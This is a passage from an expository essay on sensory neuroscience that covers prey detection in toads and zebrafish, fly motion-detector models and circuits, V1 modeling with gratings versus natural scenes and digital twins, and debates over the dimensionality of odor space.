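Larval zebrafish also hunt by sight, and researchers can image thousands of their neurons at once because their brains are transparent. In *Visuomotor Transformations Underlying Hunting Behavior in Zebrafish*, Bianco and Engert (2015) held larvae in gel and showed them 16 different moving spots, which combined two directions, two sizes, two speeds and two contrasts. A larva turns both eyes inward when it begins a hunt, so the experimenters could count hunts by tracking the eyes.

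Making a spot large multiplied its odds of triggering a hunt by 3.8, and making it dark multiplied them by 6.5. The combination of large, dark and fast multiplied the odds by another 2.5, on top of the separate effects of size and darkness. Some tectal neurons responded most strongly to similar combinations. As in the toad, the response depended on a combination of properties, which the experimenters found by testing properties together.

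Comparing two values can show which one works better, but not which of all possible values is best. Bianco and Engert's "large" spots were 13.2° across and their "small" ones 3.5°. Muto, Lal and colleagues (2017), in *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*, found pretectal neurons in zebrafish that responded most to 2.4° spots, close to the apparent size of the prey that larvae usually chose to hunt. The first study measured hunting and the second measured the responses of a group of pretectal cells, but the difference in sizes shows how much can depend on which values an experimenter includes.

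Muto and colleagues also destroyed these pretectal cells with a laser, and the larvae stopped catching prey. In toads, destroying the pretectum had increased prey-catching behavior and directed it at the wrong objects. Muto and colleagues suggest that the two sets of experiments destroyed different areas, or that the pretectum's role diverged during evolution. Like the owl and the gerbil, the toad and the zebrafish may solve the same problem with different circuits.

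### From walking beetles to a motion detector

Research on insect motion vision also started with behavior. When its surroundings appear to move, an insect turns in the same direction. This optomotor response helps it stay on course after a gust or a slip. In the 1950s Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt studied how walking beetles chose their path as patterns moved around them. *From Photons to Behaviors*, a review of fly vision, traces the standard model of motion detection to these experiments.

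A photoreceptor registers only how the brightness at one point changes over time, so its signal is the same whether a stripe moves left to right or right to left. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) explains that the nervous system has to extract direction by comparing neighboring points over time.

The Hassenstein-Reichardt correlator does this with two neighboring inputs, A and B. It delays the signal from A and multiplies it by the current signal from B. If a bright stripe moves from A to B in about the time of the delay, both signals are strong at the same moment and their product is large. Jeffress's circuit for the owl similarly relies on signals arriving at the same time.

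A mirror-image half delays the signal from B and multiplies it by the signal from A. Subtracting the second product from the first gives a positive output for motion from A to B and a negative one for motion from B to A. If a flash brightens both points together, the two products are equal and cancel.

### The response to moving stripes

The model gives precise predictions for a grating, a pattern of stripes whose brightness varies as a smooth wave. Suppose the grating has wavelength λ, the distance from one bright stripe to the next, and moves from A toward B at speed v. Distances are measured as angles seen from the eye, so λ is in degrees and v is in degrees per second. The two inputs are an angle Δφ apart.

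Each input sees v/λ bright stripes per second. This is the temporal frequency, and the angular version is ω = 2πv/λ. Input B sees the same wave as A but later, by a phase ψ = 2πΔφ/λ. With mean brightness I and brightness amplitude ΔI, the two signals are:

A(t) = I + ΔI sin(ωt)

B(t) = I + ΔI sin(ωt − ψ)

The model produces its delay with a low-pass filter, which smooths a signal over a time constant τ. The filter shrinks the wave by a factor of √(1 + ω²τ²) and makes it lag by a phase θ = arctan(ωτ). Averaged over time, the product of two waves is half the product of their amplitudes, multiplied by the cosine of the phase between them. The product of the delayed A and the current B therefore averages:

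I² + ½ΔI² cos(ψ − θ) / √(1 + ω²τ²)

In the mirror-image half, B lags by both ψ and θ, so the average is:

I² + ½ΔI² cos(ψ + θ) / √(1 + ω²τ²)

Subtracting removes I², the contribution of the mean brightness. The difference between the two cosines is 2 sin ψ sin θ, and sin θ equals ωτ / √(1 + ω²τ²). The mean response is:

R = ΔI² × sin(2πΔφ/λ) × ωτ / (1 + ω²τ²)

The last factor is zero for a stationary grating, rises to a maximum of ½ when ωτ = 1, and falls at higher frequencies. With τ = 35 ms, the maximum is at a temporal frequency of 1/(2π × 0.035), or about 4.5 Hz. The speed that produces the strongest response is that frequency times the wavelength, or about 91°/s for a wavelength of 20° and 182°/s for 40°.

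The table gives the response at four speeds for inputs 5° apart, about the spacing in a fruit fly's eye, with ΔI set to 1.

| Speed | Response at λ = 20° | Response at λ = 40° |
|---|---|---|
| 45°/s | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 91°/s | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 182°/s | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 364°/s | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The detector's response alone does not determine speed. A response of 0.40 to the finer grating could come from a speed of 45°/s or 182°/s, and a response of 0.28 to the coarser one from 91°/s or 364°/s. The response also depends on contrast, through ΔI squared, so halving the contrast lowers the strongest response in the table from 0.50 to about 0.13, which is below every other value shown.

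The sign of the output gives the direction of motion as long as the wavelength is more than twice the spacing between the inputs. Slightly finer gratings reverse the sign. With inputs 5° apart and a wavelength of 8°, the factor sin(2πΔφ/λ) is −0.71, so the model predicts that the insect will see the stripes move backward.

Babies, Lindemann and colleagues (2011), in *Contrast-Independent Biologically Inspired Motion Detection*, encountered these properties when they tried to adapt the detector for robots, which need to measure speed. They had to add a stage that corrects for contrast, and the output still depended on wavelength.

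### Testing the predictions

One strange prediction is that the best speed changes with stripe width while the best temporal frequency stays the same. Urca and Lehmann (2026) tested this in *Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips*. Thrips are about 1 mm long and have only about 60 facets in each eye. The researchers let them walk inside a rotating drum of black and white stripes and measured how fast the insects turned.

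Turning was strongest at about 150°/s when the wavelength was 45°, and at 215, 296 and 419°/s for wavelengths of 60°, 90° and 120°. Dividing each speed by its wavelength gives between 3.3 and 3.6 Hz every time. The best speed nearly tripled, whereas an insect that measured speed itself would have responded most at the same speed at every wavelength. A best frequency of 3.5 Hz implies a time constant of about 45 ms, and fitting the model to the turning data for one wavelength gave 41 ms. Each curve came from only 8 to 21 animals, and time constants from 36 to 50 ms fitted almost as well, so the frequency is better established than the exact time constant.

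Recordings from flies are consistent with this. *Neuronal representation of visual motion and orientation in the fly medulla* describes blowfly neurons that combine motion signals from a wide area. During steady motion, they respond most at 2 to 5 Hz, whatever the wavelength. Just after motion starts, they respond most at 10 to 20 Hz, which the formula above does not cover because it describes only the steady average.

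Other fly neurons depart from the model. *Columnar neurons support saccadic bar tracking in Drosophila*, a study of how flies track vertical bars, found that cells called T3 had no fixed preferred temporal frequency. The model also predicts that responses grow with the square of contrast, but according to Babies and colleagues, responses in the fly's motion-sensitive neurons do so only when contrast is very low, then level off. The basic correlator explains the optomotor response to gratings well, but not all of the fly's motion vision.

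### Finding the cells

Behavior alone could not show which neurons carry out the computation. In a CBMM talk, *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, the neuroscientist Alexander Borst says that researchers searched for the underlying circuit for decades and worked it out only in the past 10 to 15 years. They had had the hypothesis since the 1950s but lacked access to the cells. Currier, Pang and Clandinin (2023), in *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*, describe what changed: researchers gained wiring diagrams of the fly's visual system and genetic tools that let them record from, activate or silence one type of neuron at a time.

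The signals split early into two parallel pathways, one for brightening (ON) and one for darkening (OFF). Borst, Haag and Mauss report that the first cells to distinguish directions are the T4 neurons in the ON pathway and the T5 neurons in the OFF pathway. Each type has four subtypes, one each for up, down, left and right. Earlier in the pathway, two cell types, L1 and L2, supply much of the input. When researchers blocked them, the optomotor response weakened.

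The T4 cells did not work exactly as the model proposed. Theorists had suggested two ways a detector could become selective for direction. It could use multiplication to strengthen its response to motion in the preferred direction, or it could suppress its response to motion in the opposite direction, as Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed for the rabbit's retina. Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, used a telescope to stimulate neighboring points in a fly's visual field one after another while recording from single T4 cells. They found both mechanisms, in different parts of the area that each cell monitors. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* identifies the cell types behind them. Signals from Mi9 cells and from Mi1 and Tm3 cells combine in a way that resembles multiplication, and signals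 from C3 and Mi4 cells have a dividing effect.

*The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* explains that the early algorithms were designed to fit behavior and then refined to fit neurons downstream of T4 and T5. Too many different models could fit those measurements, so scientists could not have used the optomotor response alone to settle how the fly computes the direction of motion. Recordings from T5 cells themselves ruled out many of the models.

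The wiring diagram provided a separate check. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes simulated networks built from the fly's connections. In the best of them, T4 and T5 cells preferred the same directions as in real flies. The model's T4 cells combined fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighboring position, which agrees with recordings.

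Researchers are still adding to this account. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* links the preferred directions of T4 cells to the arrangement of facets in the eye. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* (Henning, Ketkar and colleagues, May 2026) added a group of feedback neurons to the circuit. *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* describes the fly as perhaps the system where researchers are closest to fully understanding a neural computation. But Currier and colleagues estimate that current work accounts for less than a quarter of the fly's visually responsive neurons.

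### Recovering the variable from the spikes

A fly needs to know how fast it is drifting off course, but the input to its motion-sensitive neurons begins as changing light on the retina. In *Features and dimensions*, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck call it wrong to think of speed as the stimulus for such a neuron. The neurons use roughly the last 150 ms of light and can resolve timing to a few milliseconds, so describing the light at even two points in the image takes about 100 numbers. If a neuron's response could depend on those numbers in any way at all, no feasible experiment could characterize it.

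The correlator model is much simpler. It passes each of two inputs through two filters, and its output depends only on the resulting four numbers. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck tested whether they could find those four numbers in a real neuron's responses without testing for them directly. They recorded from H1, a fly neuron that responds to motion across a wide area, while the fly watched stripes of one wavelength that shifted and changed contrast at random.

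They analyzed about 8,000 spikes that occurred in relative isolation and described the 400 ms of stimulus surrounding each one with 200 numbers. They then looked for directions in this 200-dimensional space along which the stimuli around spikes varied more, or less, than stimuli in general. Any property of the stimulus that H1 ignores should vary just as much around spikes as at any other time.

Four directions stood out clearly from the other 196. To check that this was not chance, the researchers repeatedly shifted the spikes in time to break their relation to the stimulus, then reran the analysis. Effects of that size almost never appeared. The four directions came mostly from two filters, one that smooths the signal over about 40 ms and one that smooths its rate of change. When the researchers combined the four numbers as the correlator does, H1's firing rate varied about a hundredfold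 with the result. Dividing by a measure of how sharply brightness changed across the image increased that to nearly a thousandfold. The basic correlator has no such division, but a more general theory of motion estimation had predicted it.

The experiment recovered a low-dimensional variable from a much larger space of possible ones. This was easier because the researchers had already limited the stimulus to one wavelength and knew from theory which combinations of the four numbers to try.

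Researchers had to discover the task variable in both toads and insects. This weakens the premise that the variable was known, if "known" means known in advance, but it doesn't weaken the claim about control. In toads and beetles, experimenters could vary a few parameters and count a simple action, which let them find the variable before they understood the neurons. In flies, the variable and the control were not enough to identify the circuit, and researchers also needed cell-specific tools.

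The correlator's failure to measure speed may not be a defect. When a pattern moves rigidly, a detector can calculate its exact speed by dividing the rate at which brightness changes over time by the rate at which it changes across space. But where brightness barely changes across space, the divisor is close to zero, which greatly magnifies any noise. The correlator multiplies signals instead, which is much more robust to noise, but its output depends on contrast and wavelength as well as speed. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck report that the best possible estimator resembles the correlator when signals are noisy and approaches the exact ratio when they are clear.

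Which of these applies depends on what the animal ordinarily sees, so it can't be determined with gratings. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) describes measurements from a camera carried on a long walk in the woods, which paired local changes in brightness with the camera's true rate of rotation. In these data, the best estimate of rotation matched the correlator's pattern when the changes in brightness were small.

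The theory also predicts that a visual system should adapt its computation to the range of scenes it encounters, and fly motion neurons do adjust to the range of stimuli they receive. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck point out that this is a serious problem for experiments with carefully chosen stimuli, because the neuron may adapt to those stimuli and perform a different computation from the one it would perform outdoors.

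## Visual cortex: simple patterns compared with natural scenes

Neuroscientists also worry that simple patterns give a misleading picture of the primary visual cortex, or V1, of cats and monkeys. For decades, experimenters studied V1 with tightly controlled stimuli that varied in only a few ways. By the early 2000s, they could also test how well the resulting models predicted responses to natural scenes.

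### From tuning curves to filters

After Hubel and Wiesel discovered that V1 cells respond to edges, experimenters moved bars and gratings across each cell's patch of the visual field and varied one parameter at a time. A typical cell had a preferred angle and a preferred spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. Hubel and Wiesel sorted the cells into simple and complex cells. Simple cells have separate regions that respond to light and to dark. Complex cells respond to both light and dark bars throughout their patch, as long as the angle and width are right.

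The standard models explain this tuning with linear filters. A filter is a grid of weights, one for each location in the image. The model multiplies the brightness at each location by its weight and adds up the results. In a filter for a simple cell, a stripe of positive weights lies beside a stripe of negative ones. An edge at the same angle as the stripes gives a large sum, while the positive and negative contributions from an edge at a very different angle tend to cancel. The model then sets negative sums to zero, because a cell cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, and squares the rest.

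The standard model of a complex cell, called the energy model, uses two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a grating's stripes are at phase φ, one filter gives a cos φ and the other gives a sin φ. The model squares both and adds them:

(a cos φ)² + (a sin φ)² = a²

The phase drops out, so the response is the same wherever the stripes fall. It still depends on angle and spatial frequency, because these determine *a*.

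Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) report in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that a simple cell's filter precisely predicts which grating the cell prefers. The filter predicts responses to other gratings less well, because it makes the tuning curves too broad. Adding a firing threshold corrects much of this error. A further correction, called normalization, divides each cell's response by the activity of other cells that view the same part of the scene. This explains why a pattern that evokes no response by itself weakens the response to the cell's preferred pattern.

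### Why gratings could not settle the matter

That effect shows why orderly tuning curves did not settle how V1 cells respond to natural scenes. If a cell were linear, its response to two patterns shown together would equal the sum of its responses to each one alone. Victor (2026) explains in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* that one measurement for each dimension of the stimulus space would then characterize the cell completely. An 8×8-pixel patch would take 64 measurements, using either spots or gratings.

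V1 cells are not linear, so their responses to simple patterns need not predict their responses to combinations of those patterns. An experimenter can't test every combination either. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, slides on his work with David Field, Olshausen calculates how many images an 8×8 patch could show. With 6 bits of gray level, each pixel can take 64 values, so there are 64<sup>64</sup>, or 2<sup>384</sup>, possible images, which is more than 10<sup>100</sup>. An experimenter who had shown one image every millisecond since the Big Bang would have shown about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The calculation also leaves out color and motion.

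Any experiment therefore has to assume which few images are worth showing and how the cell's responses to them generalize. Bars and gratings can reveal the cell's tuning only along the dimensions they vary, much as a simple task limits the dimensionality of the activity it evokes.

### How well the models predicted natural scenes

Carandini and colleagues propose that researchers can claim to know what the visual system does once they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. In their review, the eight researchers disagreed about how close the field was to passing this strict test.

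Neurons respond somewhat differently each time they receive the same stimulus, and no model can predict that noise. Researchers therefore estimate the explainable variance, which is the part of the variation in responses that a perfect model could predict from the available data. The review collects these results:

| Cells | Stimuli | How well a model predicted the responses |
|---|---|---|
| One ganglion cell from a guinea pig's retina | A spot of light that flickered at random | 81% of the variance |
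| The best-predicted simple cell in a study of ferret V1 | 500 photographs, each shown for 100 ms | Correlation of 0.73, or about 53% of the variance |
| Monkey V1 cells | Movies that imitated what a cell receives as the eyes explore a photograph | About 20% of the total variance; in a later analysis with a different model, about 40% of the explainable variance |
| Cells in V4, a later visual area | Sequences of natural images | About 10% of the explainable variance |

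The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different stimuli, timescales and measures. The retinal result also depended on fixed conditions, since a change in contrast alters the filter. But the models clearly did worse in the cortex than in the eye, and even worse in V4. The review gives 40% as the best available estimate of how well conventional models account for V1 responses to natural scenes.

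One of these studies also compared stimuli directly by estimating filters for V1 cells from rapid gratings, rapid sequences of natural images and natural movies. Filters fitted to one kind of stimulus predicted responses to that kind better than to the others. A cell's preferred angles and spatial frequencies stayed about the same across stimuli, but the pattern of what suppressed it and the timing of its responses changed. Experiments with gratings had correctly identified what the cells prefer, but had missed much of what else shapes their activity.

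*Context Matters*, a later study of macaque V1, found a similar gap between simple patterns and natural scenes. The stimulus accounted on average for 11% of the spiking statistics with gratings, 8% with moving bars and 4% with natural movies. These percentages use a different measure from explainable variance, so they can't be compared with the 40%.

### The estimate that 85% was missing

Olshausen and Field also argued that experimenters had studied only some of V1's cells. An electrode picks up cells with large spikes more easily than cells with small ones, and an experimenter searching for a cell tends to stop at one that fires often. They estimated that experimenters had missed 5 to 10% of cells because of small spikes, 5 to 10% because the cells seemed unresponsive, and 50 to 60% because of low firing rates. Allowing for overlap, they estimated that about 40% of cells had been adequately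 sampled. Models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in those cells' responses. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16%, so they concluded that about 85% of V1's function remained unexplained.

This calculation counts every unrecorded cell as unexplained. If those cells behaved like the recorded ones, the unexplained share would be 60 to 70%. The calculation also treats a share of variance as a share of function, and these could differ greatly. A model that missed a brief, rare response might explain almost as much variance but leave out something the animal needs. The 85% figure is therefore a rough guess, although the bias toward active cells is a real problem.

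Olshausen also questions whether researchers have identified V1's task. Neuroscientists often assume that simple and complex cells signal edges, but computer vision researchers had found that such filters cannot detect even the outline of an object. Images come from surfaces in a three-dimensional world, and V1 may help infer those surfaces. Experimenters can control orientation and V1 cells respond to it, but this doesn't show that orientation is V1's task variable in the way that the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears is the owl's. Premise 1 of the argument therefore fits V1 less well than the tidy tuning curves suggest.

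### Letting the spikes pick out the dimensions

In spike-triggered methods, researchers show rapid random patterns and collect the pattern that came just before each spike. The random patterns cover a much larger space of stimuli than bars and gratings do. The average of the collected patterns, called the spike-triggered average, reveals the filter of a simple cell.

For a complex cell, the average is close to blank because the cell responds equally to a pattern and its negative (light and dark swapped), and the two cancel. Spike-triggered covariance, the method that recovered four directions from a fly neuron, avoids this problem by measuring how much the collected patterns vary.

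An idealized case shows why this works. Suppose the random patterns follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the cell's firing rate is proportional to x² + y², where x and y are the outputs of its two filters. Patterns with large x or y produce more spikes, so they appear more often in the collection. Among the collected patterns, the variance along x is:

average of x²(x² + y²) / average of (x² + y²) = (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2

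The 3 is the average fourth power of a bell-curve variable with variance 1. The variance along y is also 2, but it stays at 1 in any direction unrelated to the filters. The two filters therefore stand out, even though the experimenter never specified them.

When researchers applied the method to complex cells in cat V1, most cells had two such directions. Carandini and colleagues report that these looked like simple-cell filters about a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the energy model proposed in 1985. Researchers found filters using natural images, without varying orientation on its own, and used them to predict how each cell would respond to gratings. The predicted preferred angle was off by 3.6° on average and the width of the tuning curve by 6.3°.

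Part of that agreement comes from the method, which is especially good at detecting filters whose outputs a cell squares. But artificial networks trained to imitate complex cells also tended to learn similar filters, which makes the result more convincing. Monkey cells were more complicated, with additional excitatory and suppressive filters. The recovered filters predicted responses to natural images better than the spike-triggered average did, but for most cells the predictions remained far below the accuracy that noise allows.

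Spike-triggered methods also need random patterns that make the cell fire. Victor explains that they work for many cells in the retina and V1 but miss critical aspects of selectivity in V4. Cells there can be so narrowly tuned that random noise would almost never resemble the images they respond to.

### The dispute over natural stimuli

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays on the use of natural stimuli in vision experiments. Felsen and Dan argued that natural stimuli are vital because the ultimate goal is to understand how neural circuits process what an animal encounters in its environment. Researchers therefore need to know the properties of natural stimuli and how neurons respond to them.

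The efficient coding hypothesis is one reason to expect a difference. *Complex Cells in the Brain's Vision Center Tune in to Natural Scenes* (2005) describes it as the idea that brain circuits are adapted to represent natural stimuli. Felsen, Dan and their colleagues found some support for it in cat complex cells. Natural images and random patterns revealed similar filters, but the cells responded more strongly to the filters' preferred features when these appeared in natural images. Olshausen argues that, since nobody can test every image, experimenters should look for important nonlinear effects where they are most likely to appear, among the images that the visual system evolved to process.

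Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, agree that a good model must predict responses to natural scenes, but they object to using those scenes to build it. In photographs, many properties occur together. For example, neighboring points tend to have similar brightness, and edges tend to continue from one place to the next. If a cell fires when a contour appears, the experimenter can't easily tell whether it responded to the contour or to something that usually accompanies contours. Correcting for these correlations requires assumptions about how the cell works, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

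Rust and Movshon also argue that the simplest explanation for the low prediction scores is that the models lacked known mechanisms. By 2005, experiments with bars, gratings and other synthetic stimuli had shown that models of V1 cells need extra filters, and that the cells adjust to brightness and contrast, adapt to what they have recently seen, and respond less when certain patterns appear outside their usual patch. The models tested on natural scenes left most of this out. If a complete model did fail, Rust and Movshon say, natural images would not reveal what was missing, and researchers would have to design artificial stimuli to find it.

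Olshausen replies that the models' errors don't fit that explanation. In the relay station between the eye and V1, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of activity. Its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts, and adjusting for contrast can often fix them. In V1, the models miss some bursts entirely and predict others that never occur. He suspects that each cell's activity depends on the network around it. It is also difficult to test how surroundings affect a cell with gratings, because the number of possible arrangements is enormous.

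Neither side could settle the question in 2005. Rust and Movshon point out that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that their full model could not capture. But they concede that nobody could fit the full model to an individual cell, so nobody could have shown such a failure.

Some later work supports their caution. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, examined a model of V1 that had been tuned to predict how people rate the quality of distorted photographs. It predicted the ratings well but failed to reproduce a basic effect called cross-masking, in which fine horizontal stripes are easier to see against a background of coarse stripes than against one of fine stripes. The photographs contained no systematic examples of this effect, so tuning on them did not ensure that the model would reproduce it. The researchers used simple striped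 patterns to find the problem and correct it, and the corrected model still performed competitively on the photographs. Although this model predicted people's judgments rather than the activity of neurons, a model fitted to neurons' responses to photographs could have the same flaw.

*Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* examines how finely certain retinal cells divide up their patch of the image before combining the parts. Random noise revealed a best scale, but a natural movie did not, because natural scenes contain little fine detail for the cells to respond to.

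The case for natural stimuli is stronger beyond V1, and Rust and Movshon accept that natural images may be the best or only way to begin there. Victor describes such images as a shortcut to the small range of possible stimuli to which a selective cell responds. He also suspects that natural images look uncontrolled mainly because researchers don't yet understand their mathematics. For example, a simple argument explains why the power in natural images is inversely proportional to the square of spatial frequency. Someone who steps forward into a natural scene sees another natural scene, in which the remaining objects look larger, so the statistics must be the same at every scale. Only that pattern of power meets this requirement.

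Stimuli could be both realistic and controlled if researchers could describe natural images with a modest number of parameters. One study that Victor cites captured a wide range of natural textures with as few as 16 numbers. Entire scenes are far more complex than textures, and he calls his view speculative. "Motion clouds" already offer a compromise. They are moving textures that mix many orientations and spatial frequencies in proportions the experimenter sets. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* recommends them as rich stimuli that remain under parametric control.

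### Digital twins

A digital twin is an artificial network trained to predict how individual recorded neurons respond to images. It uses one image-processing network to model many neurons, and a small separate part learns how each neuron's response depends on that network's output. Researchers can test the twin on far more images than any animal could view.

Researchers have already used digital twins to look for responses to features other than edges. Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026) reports that a team used them to identify a new kind of selectivity in mouse visual cortex. In Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, team member Andreas Tolias explains that the cells respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which could help separate an object from its background.

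*Letting the neural code speak* used twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons from macaques to turn each neuron's preferences into words. The procedure had four steps:

1. The twin predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers kept the 15 with the highest predictions. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, they also kept the 15 with the lowest.
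2. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each photograph, then summarized each set of captions as a short description of what excites or suppresses the neuron. For one V4 neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature.
3. An image generator made new pictures from the descriptions.
4. The researchers searched for the rotation, size and position of each picture that gave the most extreme predicted response.

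A description of what excites a neuron passed if the best picture made from it scored above 95% of the photographs. In V4, 96.1% of neurons passed, compared with only 8.8% when the researchers applied the same search to random photographs. In V1, the figures were 96.1% and 8.1%. A description of what suppresses a neuron passed if the score fell below the 5th percentile. In V4, 97.6% of the neurons tested passed. In V1, only 56.6% did, compared with 23.5% for random photographs.

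No monkey saw the new pictures, so the test shows only that the descriptions fit the twins. The researchers kept only neurons whose twins predicted responses to images they had not been trained on with a correlation above 0.4, which excluded almost half of the V4 neurons. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance, so some of the twins that passed may be poor stand-ins for their neurons.

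The networks that generated the captions and pictures and the network at the core of the V4 twin all learned from similar collections of photographs, so their outputs might match one another better than they match a real neuron's responses. Random photographs scored far lower on the same twins, so shared training cannot explain the whole result, but the descriptions might still fail on very different kinds of images. Reaching the top 5% is also an easier test than matching the 15 photographs a description was based on.

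For V1, the language model often failed to specify where a feature should appear, how large it should be or at what angle, and the search in step 4 supplied these. Angle and size are much of what the classic tuning curves measure. The researchers say their method rediscovered oriented edges in V1 without built-in knowledge of neuroscience, and they count this as a check on it. However, they asked for spatial properties such as orientation in their instructions, and the language model was probably trained on a lot of text about V1. They also acknowledge that the descriptions revealed no qualitatively new tuning in either area.

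### Prediction without a named variable

By the test at the start of Carandini and colleagues' review, a perfect twin would mean that researchers knew what V1 does. But the review also calls for models that describe a neuron's computation compactly. A twin predicts responses correctly without showing which property of the image mattered, and *Letting the neural code speak* acknowledges that such networks remain opaque.

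Describing a neuron in words partly identifies the variable it responds to. A phrase such as "eye-like feature" lets a researcher predict which new images will excite the neuron, and experiments can show that the description is wrong. But the phrase doesn't define a scale. There is no agreed way to make an image 10% more eye-like, whereas an experimenter can rotate a bar from 0° to 90° and plot the response at each step.

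Researchers may also discover a scale that has no name. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke and colleagues used digital twins to show that many neurons in visual cortex respond along an axis: one kind of feature excites them and another suppresses them. A reviewer praised the identification of these new axes but wrote that "it remains unclear what exactly these axes are and how they arise." Researchers who look for unnamed features in language models have the same difficulty.

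Good prediction is still a form of knowledge, and it may be enough for some purposes, such as choosing an image that will strongly drive a given cell. But a twin does not provide a bottom-up explanation, because researchers train it on images and responses, and its internal units may not match the cells that produce the response. The simulated fly networks came closer to an explanation because their structure came from the fly's wiring diagram.

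A twin could, however, help researchers find a variable worth controlling, as Ewert did for toads by testing cardboard shapes. They could use it to screen a million images, form a hypothesis about what matters, and then design simple stimuli to test the hypothesis in the animal. Rust and Movshon recommend exploring with natural images and testing with artificial ones in areas where researchers do not yet know what the cells respond to.

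## Smell: a sense without agreed stimulus coordinates

A digital twin can predict how a neuron will respond to a photograph without providing a scale for ordering photographs. In smell, researchers lack such a scale even for the simplest stimuli. Wavelength orders pure colors and frequency orders pure tones, but nobody has found an agreed, small set of numbers that orders odors. Smell evolved, as vision did, and biologists know much of its anatomy, so it is a natural comparison for the claim that a known, low-dimensional task variable makes bottom-up explanation possible.

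### Receptors and their combinations

Smelling begins when odorants, the molecules that carry a smell, bind to receptor proteins on nerve cells in the nose. Humans have about 400 types of odorant receptor and mice have more than 1,000, but each nerve cell carries only one type. *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2004* explains that cells with the same type send their fibers to the same glomerulus, a tiny cluster of connections in the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smell.

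Many receptors respond to a range of odorants, so it usually takes a combination of active receptor types to identify a smell. Researchers call this a combinatorial code. If each of 400 types could only be on or off, there would be 2<sup>400</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>120</sup>.

Color vision also works by comparing receptors, but it has only three types, and all three respond to wavelength. Doty (2025), in *Odors as cognitive constructs*, contrasts this with smell, where 400 receptor types respond to about 5,000 chemical parameters. The effect of two lights on a receptor in the eye is also the sum of their separate effects, whereas in smell one odorant can block a receptor that another activates.

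Similar molecules can smell very different, so chemical structure does not provide a reliable ordering of odors. *Hierarchies of smell* gives examples in which adding a single methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, leaves the odor of some molecules unchanged and abolishes it in others. Molecules with unrelated structures can also smell nearly the same. *GraphNOSE* (2026) adds that some odorants change character as their concentration changes. The formula for neural task complexity needs a distance over which neighboring stimuli evoke similar activity, and the usual measures of chemical similarity do not reliably provide one.

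### A trillion odors

The common claim that people can distinguish 10,000 odors goes back to a 1927 study that proposed four elementary sensations with nine levels each, which gives 9<sup>4</sup>, or 6,561, combinations. Later writers rounded this up. Bushdid, Magnasco and colleagues (2014) tried to replace that estimate with a measurement in *Humans can Discriminate more than one Trillion Olfactory Stimuli*.

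They started with 128 odorants of similar strength and mixed 10, 20 or 30 of them in equal parts. In each test, a person sniffed three vials, two of which held the same mixture, and picked the odd one out. The analysis covered 26 people and 260 pairs of mixtures. People did better when the two mixtures shared fewer components. A line fitted to the results implied that most people could tell two mixtures apart if the mixtures shared less than 51.17% of their components, so two mixtures of 30 would have to differ in about 15.

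Bushdid and colleagues then treated every possible mixture as a point in a space, with the distance between two mixtures equal to the number of components in one that the other lacks. They asked how many balls, each as wide as the just-distinguishable distance d, would fit in this space. For mixtures of 30, the number is:

z = C(128, 30) / [sum over x from 0 to d/2 of C(30, x) × C(98, x)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The numerator is the number of possible mixtures, 1.54 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Each term in the denominator is the number of mixtures made by swapping x of the 30 components for x of the other 98. At the measured d, the denominator is about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so z is 1.72 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or 1.72 trillion. They called this a lower limit, since the world contains far more than 128 odorants. The estimate is very sensitive to d, and z would have been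 more than 30 times smaller if d had been 16 instead of 14.

### The assumption behind the number

*On the dimensionality of odor space* (Meister, 2015) argues that the calculation assumes the dimensions of odor perception, which should have been measured. It treats each of the 128 odorants as an independent dimension, so that changing any component makes a mixture smell more different, and in a distinct way. Nothing in the experiment supported this assumption.

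He tested the method on simulated senses for which he knew the answer. One was a toy microbe that finds every odorant either attractive (+1) or repellent (−1). It adds up the values of a mixture's 30 components and has three responses: approval if the total is above 2, disgust if it is below −2, and indifference otherwise. The method gives an estimate of about 900 billion distinguishable odors for the microbe. For a model of human color vision that can distinguish a million colors, it gives more than 10<sup>27</sup>.

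Meister's third model came closest to the human experiment. He gave each odorant a random angle on a circle, so that perception had a single dimension. A mixture's angle was the direction of the sum of its components, plus noise. The model had one adjustable number, the amount of noise, and it reproduced the human results well, yet it could distinguish only 10 odors. The human data are therefore compatible with 10 odors, a trillion, or anything in between.

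The method fails because the experiment shows only that neighboring balls tend to smell different, and distant balls might smell the same. Meister compares the balls to pennies packed flat on a table. Three colors are enough to paint any number of pennies so that no two touching pennies match.

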